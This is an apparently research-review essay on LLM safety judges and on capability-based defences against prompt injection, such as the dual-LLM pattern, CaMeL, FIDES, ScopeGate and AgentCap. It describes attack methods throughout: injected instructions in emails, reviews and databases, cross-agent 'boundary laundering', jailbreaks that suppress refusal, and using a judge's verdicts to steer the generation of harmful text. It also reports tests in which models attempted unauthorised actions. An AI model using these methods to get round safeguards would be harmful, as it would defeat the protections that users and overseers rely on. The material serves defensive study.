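A model that has identified who is speaking, or recognized that text is harmful, still has to connect that information to a decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's message. Harmful requests produced similar states at the end of the request whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while the states at the end of the prompt reflected whether it would refuse.

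To test whether harm and refusal were separate signals, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing a model's internal state in the direction associated with harm changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing it in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model refuse to carry out harmless requests. Evidently, a model's verdict on harm in a small judging task like this one can be separate from its tendency to refuse.

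Some jailbreaks weakened mainly the refusal signal, and training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal. It identified 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks that had worked on the model Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%.

Later studies mostly agree that the signals differ. They often measure the difference by the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 for a reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in internal state that accompanies refusal, and found a cosine within 0.10 of zero in every layer. Chua and colleagues found that the directions overlapped in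 the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and separated in the later ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the two signals as partially distinct, with the harm signal easier to detect over the course of an attack.

A low cosine can be misleading, however. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a small Qwen model refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, but only 8% of those in plain language. A sample with many harmless but alarming requests makes refusal look less connected to harm than it is. When the researchers varied harm and alarming language independently, refusal depended mainly on harm.

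These findings are compatible, because one signal can cause another and still be separate from it. The connection also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that refusal tracked harm in two of four models and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models use much the same refusal signal when they don't know an answer as when they decline a harmful request, so the signal can't simply represent harm.

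Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection by training models so that the two signals appear together. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on two models without making them refuse more harmless requests. But a judge trained this way might refuse to score harmful text.

### From message roles to task roles

Better tracking of message roles would help with only some of the attacks on judges. Marking an essay as data, perhaps by putting it in a tool message, should make it harder for text in the essay to control the grade. But when a user in a bare chat asks for scores and then for examples, every role tag is correct and there is no imitation to detect.

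Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on conversations made of random tokens, then flagged any tool output that the model represented as coming from a user. The probes separated clean conversations from successful attacks almost perfectly, partly because the application always knows each message's true role. A similar detector for task roles would need a record of the intended task. A company that uses a model only to score posts has that record, but a general chatbot doesn't.

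Some more direct evidence about tasks comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed about 0.001% or less of a model's weights, choosing those that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The models then produced far less harmful text, even under jailbreaks, and largely kept the ability to detect and explain harm. However, they also began refusing to detect and explain it, so the researchers had to supply the start of an answer to show that the ability remained. We would not expect these refusals if a model kept clearly separate permissions for judging harmful text and writing it.

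One possible remedy is to tag the task itself. Ye and colleagues argue that message roles are useful because they separate objectives that conflict in training, such as exploratory reasoning and a concise final answer, and they ask what other roles might be worth adding. A judging role is a plausible candidate, but an attacker could imitate it too if models inferred the task from a request's wording, as they often infer the speaker from style.

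## How far judging can be separated from generating

If labels in the text can't reliably keep a model to one task, a developer can instead limit the judge by giving judging and generating separate instructions, kinds of output or models. The table lists four arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Separation | What the judge loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt | Nothing | All its abilities and a free choice of words |
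| Restricted output | The power to send its own text to the user | Its knowledge, and any reasoning it writes in private |
| Read-out from internal activations | The power to write anything, even in private | Its knowledge, which the text under review can still influence |
| Different weights | The generator's permissions, and perhaps the ability to write | Whatever its own output allows |

The order isn't strict, because developers can combine these arrangements. A separate model that sends users long explanations is probably easier to misuse than a shared model that can only return "yes" or "no".

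### A different prompt

The simplest separation is to call the same model twice. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model writes mathematical proofs and another grades them in a fresh conversation. The reasoning is that checking a proof seems easier than finding one. The fresh conversation hides the solver's earlier text from the grader, but the grader can still do everything the solver can, so a user who can talk to the grader can ask it for an example.

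A prompt affects whether a model uses its judgement. Chu and colleagues found that a safety-check prompt made harmful translations rarer. They also found that telling models to skip the check made little difference, apparently because the models don't check by default.

Good judgement under one prompt is also a poor predictor of behaviour under another. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports how often open models scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying a harm but still scored 3 or more for giving harmful guidance. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance.

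### How much a verdict can carry

A developer can also limit the form of the output. In constrained decoding, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes, a program checks which tokens would be valid at each step and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the only valid outputs are "safe" and "unsafe", no prompt can make the judge write an essay, whereas refusal training can fail. Some agent systems restrict outputs to fixed types for similar reasons.

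The idea of limiting what a program can send out predates the confused deputy. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. For a judge, we can calculate the most information each kind of output could carry. A choice among *k* labels carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit.

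| Output | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| Score from 1 to 10 | log₂ 10 | 3.32 bits |
| Twelve yes/no answers | 12 × log₂ 2 | 12 bits |
| 300-token explanation, vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 300 × log₂ 100,000 | about 5,000 bits |

A 300-token explanation could carry as much information as 1,500 ten-point scores or nearly 5,000 safe/unsafe verdicts. These figures use upper limits on what each output can carry. Readable prose carries far less than 5,000 bits in 300 tokens, because most sequences of tokens aren't sentences. Predictable verdicts also carry less than their maximum of one bit each. If a judge returns "safe" 99% of the time, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average.

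The company should also decide in advance which question the judge answers. A user who can ask the judge any yes/no question about a text could learn its contents piece by piece. This is much harder if the judge only ever answers whether a post breaks the forum's rules.

A judge can also leak information outside its verdict. Lampson listed a program's bill as a possible channel, and if a judge's private reasoning is billed by the token, the bill reveals how long that reasoning was. This leak is minor compared with 300 tokens of text.

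Restricting a judge to fixed answers doesn't by itself stop the text under review from controlling the verdict. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed answers and don't write text, on choosing the better of two answers. Adding a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse answer reversed 0% to 49% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. The same note reversed 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small text generator acting as a judge. Five of the decision models did about as well as the large language models in the study, so a judge that doesn't write text can still be robust.

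### When the judge has to explain itself

Someone whose post was removed from a forum may want to know why, and an auditor may want to check the judge's reasons. But letting the judge write explanations means letting it generate free text, which an attacker could again try to control through the post being judged.

A judge that marks an answer to a chess puzzle "wrong" reveals very little. To explain why the move is wrong, it may well have to show the opponent's best reply, and a full explanation may include the solution. Similarly, a judge that explains exactly why a set of harmful instructions wouldn't work is close to correcting them. OpenAI's exception for classifying harmful text doesn't allow a model to fill in missing parts, but a precise explanation of what is missing can supply them.

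A developer can avoid this by dropping the explanation or by hiding it. Dropping it often makes the judge less accurate:

- On JudgeBench, where judges have to work out which of two answers is correct, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 was right 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 93.1% with it. When it had to pick the best of 16 answers, its accuracy was 74.4% without reasoning and 91.2% with it.
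- *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a gain of about 10 percentage points from reasoning in small Qwen 3 models, for less than twice the computation.
- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the written explanation and measured consistency. On its harder test, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few strong ones stayed stable or improved slightly.

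Whether a judge loses accuracy by skipping reasoning depends on the task. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) compared ten-token verdicts from 13 small models with verdicts the same models gave after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Eight of the 13 did better with short verdicts on mathematics, while eight did better with reasoning on general tasks. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

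The mathematics result is less surprising given that the judges also had the correct answer, so marking was mostly a matter of comparing two results. Subramanian found something similar when the judges were given one reference answer per question, written by GPT-5.6. Of the 14 decision models, 11 then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A judge evidently doesn't need to reason if another model has already worked out the answer.

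Reference answers are harder to provide for a safety judge, since an answer to a harmful request could itself be harmful. A written policy might replace them, but these experiments don't show whether it would help as much.

Hiding the judge's explanation keeps more of the accuracy. The judge can still reason at length, but a program passes only the verdict, a bit or two, to the user. The user therefore can't contest the reasoning. If the program keeps no record of it, an auditor can't check it either and can only compare verdicts with human labels.

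That comparison is better at finding general bias than individual mistakes. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic proof grader on proofs from 14 models. The grader's average grades had a correlation with human experts' grades of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human checks where individual grades have to be right.

Written explanations are also imperfect evidence, because a reader can challenge a bad reason more easily than notice a missing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review the lists. The models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. An auditor reading a judge's explanation may have the same difficulty noticing omissions.

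### Reading the verdict from inside the model

A developer can also obtain a verdict without prompting the model for one or having it generate any text. Software runs the model on the text being judged, and a probe like those used to detect message roles turns the model's internal activations into a score.

A probe on a judge model can be more accurate than the model's own verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same models agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that difference comes from length, since always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

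The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Over eight benchmarks, the probes averaged 72.1% and the models' verdicts 62.5%, after averaging over both orders of presentation. On JudgeBench the figures were 54.8% and 54.5%, and the probes had no advantage on tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric. A probe can apparently recover a judgement that superficial features have distorted, but it can't replace reasoning that the model hasn't done.

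In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found that probes usually agreed with experts about summary quality better than the judges' reported scores did. Each probe used only a few dozen internal features.

A probe measures only what its developer trained it to measure, so a user can't switch it to another task by prompting. But the text under review still affects the activations the probe reads. Anyone who controls the machine can also still use the model's weights to generate text.

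### Different weights

With a separate judge, the generator no longer needs permission to handle harmful text for scoring. Its developer can train it to refuse more consistently, and the judge needs no connection to the user. This resembles splitting Tymshare's compiler into two programs so that neither holds both authorities. The separation works only if the judge's output is also restricted, because a judge that can write freely to users can still be led to write harmful examples.

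Using a different model can also improve the judging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They considered a system that keeps generating answers until a judge accepts one. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of answers it accepts that are correct. The benefit of adding the judge is therefore

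gain = judge's precision − generator's accuracy.

The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers if they or a related model had written them.

A generator that doesn't judge is harder to build. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Newer models that reason before answering seem to judge their own drafts as part of writing them.

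### Could a judge lack the ability to write?

The safest judge would recognise harmful text without being able to produce it. Whether such a judge is possible depends on how much of the ability to write is needed for judging.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) suggested that writing might be easier for a model than judging, proposing that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do the same. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The hypothesis is about how models compare with people, so it doesn't require models to be worse at judging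 than at writing.

More recent studies generally find that models judge better than they generate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap: recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and appreciating good writing is easier than producing it. They studied the first kind by training eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts declined faster than their ability to verify them.

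Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between judging and generating, since guessing would get half the yes/no questions right but almost none of the scores.

Chen and colleagues gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which penalises both missed words and wrongly included ones and has a maximum of 1. As Qwen2.5 models got larger, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

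But the same models scored about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as a short program, so they could express the rule but had trouble applying it to a whole list at once. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap on this kind of task from 0.26 to 0.01. On a harder task, writing tests for programs, reasoning reduced Claude Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

A small judge could therefore recognise some things that it can't write. This may not hold for a large model, since more training on a subject or more time to reason can close the gap between recognising and writing. None of these studies measured that gap for harmful text.

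### Using a judge to guide a generator

Even a judge that can't write can help another model write. Let *x* be a draft and *y* the event that the judge approves it. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*).

The generator gives the probability *p*(*x*) of writing each draft *x*, and the judge gives the probability *p*(*y* | *x*) of approving it. Together, these probabilities define a generator of approved drafts.

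The simplest way to use this is to keep generating drafts until the judge approves one. Suppose a model writes birthday verses and a judge approves those that rhyme and scan. If 1% of drafts pass, it takes 100 drafts on average to get an approved verse. The chance of at least one in 300 drafts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A 95% chance that at least one draft passes takes about 3/*p* drafts, where *p* is the share that pass. If one draft in a million passes, that is about three million drafts. The generator must be able to write a suitable verse, and the judge must be able to recognise it. If half the verses the judge approves are bad, the user will get a bad one half the time.

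The calculation also shows the limit of the channel-size argument. A judge with a narrow output cannot dictate a text, but a few bits can be enough to select one. Selecting the drafts that pass a 1% test changes the generator's output distribution by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) considers a similar method, in which the judge picks the draft it rates highest out of *n*. A common formula for the change is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 6.8 bits for 300 drafts. The finished verse contains far more information than this, but nearly all of it comes from the generator.

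Generating whole drafts and throwing most of them away is inefficient. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) instead uses a classifier to predict, from an unfinished draft, whether the finished text will have the desired property. The classifier learns this from labels on finished texts. At each step, *FUDGE* multiplies the generator's probability for each likely next token by the classifier's prediction for the draft with that token added.

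They tested this by giving GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. It never succeeded by itself. Further training on similar text raised its success rate to 21%. Using three small classifiers to guide the model instead, without changing its weights, raised the rate to 44%.

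A probe that reads its verdict from a model's activations cannot write text itself, but the verdict can still guide what that model writes. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that a safety probe's score on an unfinished answer predicted how safe the rest would be. It then simulated safer generation by discarding the possible continuations with the worst scores.

### Making misuse more expensive

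A developer can make it harder to use a judge as a guide for generation, though separating the two can't make generation independent of judging. For example, a limit of 50 verdicts a day would spread the 300 drafts over six days. This wouldn't help much against someone who can open many accounts or run a similar judge on their own computer.

A developer can also make each verdict less informative. A lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, can take up to 10,000 attempts to solve if it only opens or stays shut. If it also shows how many dials are correct, fewer than 40 attempts are enough, because the user can solve one dial at a time. A detailed score helps someone revise a draft in the same way.

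*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured this effect in attacks on seven language models. When attackers could adapt each attempt to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information each reply gave about success. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen.

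The paper also derives a minimum number of queries, log₂(1/*ε*)/*I*, where *ε* is the acceptable chance of error and *I* is the number of bits leaked per query. This can't be a strict minimum in every case. If a reply reveals the answer to a yes/no question, it leaks one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives about ten queries for an error below one in a thousand. The measured relationship is better evidence for hiding scores than the proof.

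Coarse verdicts may lose little useful information. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* argues that a grader can often tell whether a proof is correct but not how close a wrong one is to being right, especially if the grader can't solve the problem itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made 27 comparisons between one text-free decision model and language-model judges. The decision model was clearly better in four, three of which used yes/no answers, and clearly worse in four, all of which used graded scales. But a moderation team that uses scores to decide which posts to review first would lose information if it had only yes/no verdicts.

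These measures apply to individual replies or to the number of replies, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) points out that many replies can be harmful together even if each is safe alone. It proposes limiting the total information a series of replies reveals, partly by adding randomness to the replies. Adding randomness to a judge's replies would cause errors that also affect honest users.

A service can keep the exact score secret, but users will usually find out whether it blocked their text, which gives them up to one bit of information per attempt. The score can't be hidden when a reward judge trains a generator, because the training process uses it to determine which outputs to encourage.

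## Capability-based designs for systems built on language models

Restricting a judge to a fixed set of answers limits what it can output, whatever it has read. Designers of AI agents have applied the same idea to actions such as sending email and moving money. They assume that a model may follow any instruction it reads, so they use ordinary software outside the model to control which actions it can take.

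### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early design of this kind. He was concerned about a confused deputy problem in which an assistant that can delete its owner's email reads a message from a stranger asking it to do so. His design splits the assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can use tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

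A request to summarise the latest email goes through five steps:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
3. The privileged model, which has seen only the name, asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
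5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He still called the solution "pretty bad", partly because the protection would be undone by a single programming mistake that let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

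### CaMeL

Hiding text from the privileged model doesn't protect the values it uses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example, which Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there. As with Tymshare's billing file, the deputy uses its own permission on a target that the attacker chose.

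The paper's remedy, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
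3. The interpreter asks the quarantined model for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and this address isn't one, the system can ask the user to approve it.

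*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call. Neither model takes part in this final check. An injection can change the value of a variable but can't give the privileged model new instructions.

CaMeL's capabilities are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. A separate policy determines what may be done with the value. Unlike holding one of Hardy's capabilities, holding a tagged value doesn't give anyone permission to do anything, so CaMeL is closer to provenance tracking.

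CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch that a program takes. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false unless a secret bank balance is above some threshold. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, and `rich` keeps its public tag even though its value reveals that the balance is above the threshold. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gap. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks.

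### FIDES and typed answers

CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole program before anything runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the main model chooses one step at a time.

Each piece of data in FIDES has a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. One untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted.

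When a tool returns data that would lower the integrity of the conversation, FIDES hides that data in a variable. Its two main policies allow an important action only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation, and allow information to go only to people permitted to read it.

Sometimes the main model has to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose the next step. For example, a user may ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and constrained decoding ensures that the answer has that form. The label then also records the type of the answer, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

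yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can let the agent act on an untrusted yes/no answer while blocking untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues reason that a yes/no answer is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. That seems right, but the answer can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4. Someone who planted text in the reviews might change the answer to yes and get the hotel booked, even though the main model never read that text.

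### Task completion, security and cost

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues combined its 97 user tasks with 36 attack tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent and 21 against FIDES, while none succeeded against either with the checks on. Hiding data therefore matters mainly because it lets the agent finish more tasks while the checks are on.

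The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments from the results for each.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Basic, with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50% | 61% |

With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES had a task completion rate about 16 percentage points higher than the basic agent with the same checks, but 23 points lower than the basic agent without checks.

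Costa and colleagues obtained their security result under favourable conditions. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a company could not know in advance which fields attackers would target. They also tested the system without typed outputs because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the absence of successful attacks is no evidence for or against typed outputs.

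CaMeL's reported results vary between evaluations. Willison quotes its designers as writing that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing system, also found no successful attacks on CaMeL but reports that it completed only 30% of tasks when there was no attack. Some of the difference may come from whether CaMeL's policy checks were turned on. Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves its completion rate on the banking tasks.

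The designs also use more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured CaMeL and FIDES on 17 desktop computer tasks. CaMeL raised input tokens from 1.8 million to 3.0 million and output tokens from about 13,000 to 456,000. It cost $5.40, excluding a model the researchers ran on their own machine. FIDES used 51.7 million input tokens and cost $76.07. Costa and colleagues say they had not optimised FIDES for efficiency. It consults a model at every step, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

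### When one agent instructs another

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and a guarantee for each agent doesn't extend to the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third, an orchestrator, gave both instructions. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack.

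The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated it as untrusted data, and it didn't change their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

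Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The gain over ordinary CaMeL is small on this benchmark, but the example shows that an attacker who looks for the gap can find it. A judge creates the same gap if its written explanation goes into another model's prompt as an instruction.

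### Having a tool and being entitled to use it

Many companies build agents with ready-made frameworks, which offer less protection than these research systems. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, which the paper calls capability gating. By default, none checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. If an agent has a refund tool and the model supplies a valid-looking account number, the framework makes the refund.

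The gap matters because models propose such calls. In a separate test of 27 models by the same author, the cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the leading models in 19%.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if

- the policy lists the tool,
- restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list,
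- any amount of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling,
- the call carries a key that prevents accidental repetition, where the policy requires one.

Anything else fails, including a call that causes an error. The operator has to write the policy without model output, because an injection that influenced the approved list could add the attacker's account to it.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An earlier version had let through an amount that was "not a number". An attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked those too. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

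These results mostly show that the program enforces its list correctly. In the payment tests, the approved list contained one account, so any other account had to fail. The published check also doesn't verify who chose the value. If a company had approved two suppliers, an attacker could redirect a payment from one to the other and the payment would still pass the check. The Tymshare compiler would have had the same weakness even if it had been allowed to write only to the statistics file.

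*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents AgentCap, which adds a check on where values come from. A policy can require that the recipient of a payment appear in the user's request or another trusted source. If the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, the call fails. An approved call gets a signed token that expires quickly and covers only that action and resource.

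On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, task completion fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's own descriptions of its tools and tasks. Writing policies would be harder for a company whose users make less predictable requests.

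A different weakness appears when several agents share a task but don't all need the same permissions. When coding agents fix a bug, one of them needs permission to edit the source code, but the one that runs the tests doesn't. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested CapScope, a system that gives each agent its own permissions. It sets the limits for the whole task from the user's request and the project's file names, before any agent reads the files.

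| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most useful, because both policies fit the task but only CapScope divides the permissions. However, the test covered only five small projects and one model. Despite the paper's title, the agents still name files with ordinary strings, as Tymshare's users did. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope checks those names against a list and isn't a true capability system. CapScope also can't stop an injection from misusing a permission held by the agent that reads it.

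### The judge as a quarantined component

A judge fits the quarantined role because it needs to read untrusted text but doesn't need tools. On a forum, a program could fetch a post and give it to a judge that can return only "keep", "remove" or "refer to a person". The program would check that the answer is one of the three and apply it to the post it fetched. The judge shouldn't return the post's number, because a hostile post could then make it return the number of a different post.

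Users can't converse with this judge, and the program would reject a written example, so the arrangement blocks the role-switching attack.

A capability-based design does much less to protect the verdict. An email assistant that acts on an untrusted yes/no answer accepts a small risk to finish a larger job, whereas a judge's whole job is to give that answer. Integrity labels don't help, because every verdict on an untrusted post is itself untrusted and the company has to endorse them all, as with the graded essays.

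One response is to put a second check after the judge. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system where a model called the Validator approves actions and an Executor carries them out. They tested it on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In one experiment, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The Executor carried out every unsafe action when it relied on the approvals alone, and none when it also checked a separate written policy.

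The policy succeeded because it already separated safe actions from unsafe ones in all 60 tasks. Companies tend to use a judge for questions that a written rule can't settle, such as whether a post is a threat or a joke. A second check based on a policy would have no rule to apply to those questions.

In another experiment, a working Validator read material that included a fake approval. It approved none of the unsafe actions, but the fake approval led it to reject 49% of the safe ones. Adding a model that removed such claims beforehand reduced these mistaken rejections to 7%. Injected text can therefore do harm through a typed verdict even when it doesn't produce the verdict the attacker wanted.

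### When the user is the attacker

The designs for agents protect a user from other people's text. Willison's privileged model, FIDES, and AgentCap all treat the user's request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists the same assumption as a gap in CaMeL, along with the lack of checks on the agent's final output.

Both gaps matter when a user in a bare chat asks for scores and then for a harmful example. The request goes through the trusted channel straight to the privileged model. There is no untrusted data to quarantine and no tool call to check, so the harmful example would reach the user labelled as trusted.

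The guarantees also apply to actions and the movement of data much more than to the content of a reply. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include the CaMeL designer Ilia Shumailov, define an agent as CaMeL-secure if its tool calls follow a plan made from trusted information and obey the policies. A reply that involves no tool call satisfies both conditions whatever it contains.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant describe a place as gorgeous and worth a visit. They don't count it as a successful injection, because it changes neither the agent's actions nor who can see private data. They add that the sentence still has an untrusted label, so an application could flag it or hide it. That would help a traveller who received planted advice, but not in a jailbreak, where the user asked for the text. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao likewise say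 that AgentCap can't monitor attacks that seek only a written response, and ScopeGate doesn't restrict text sent to the user. Leaving out such attacks is reasonable for software that protects payments, but it leaves out all of the harm in a role-switching attack.

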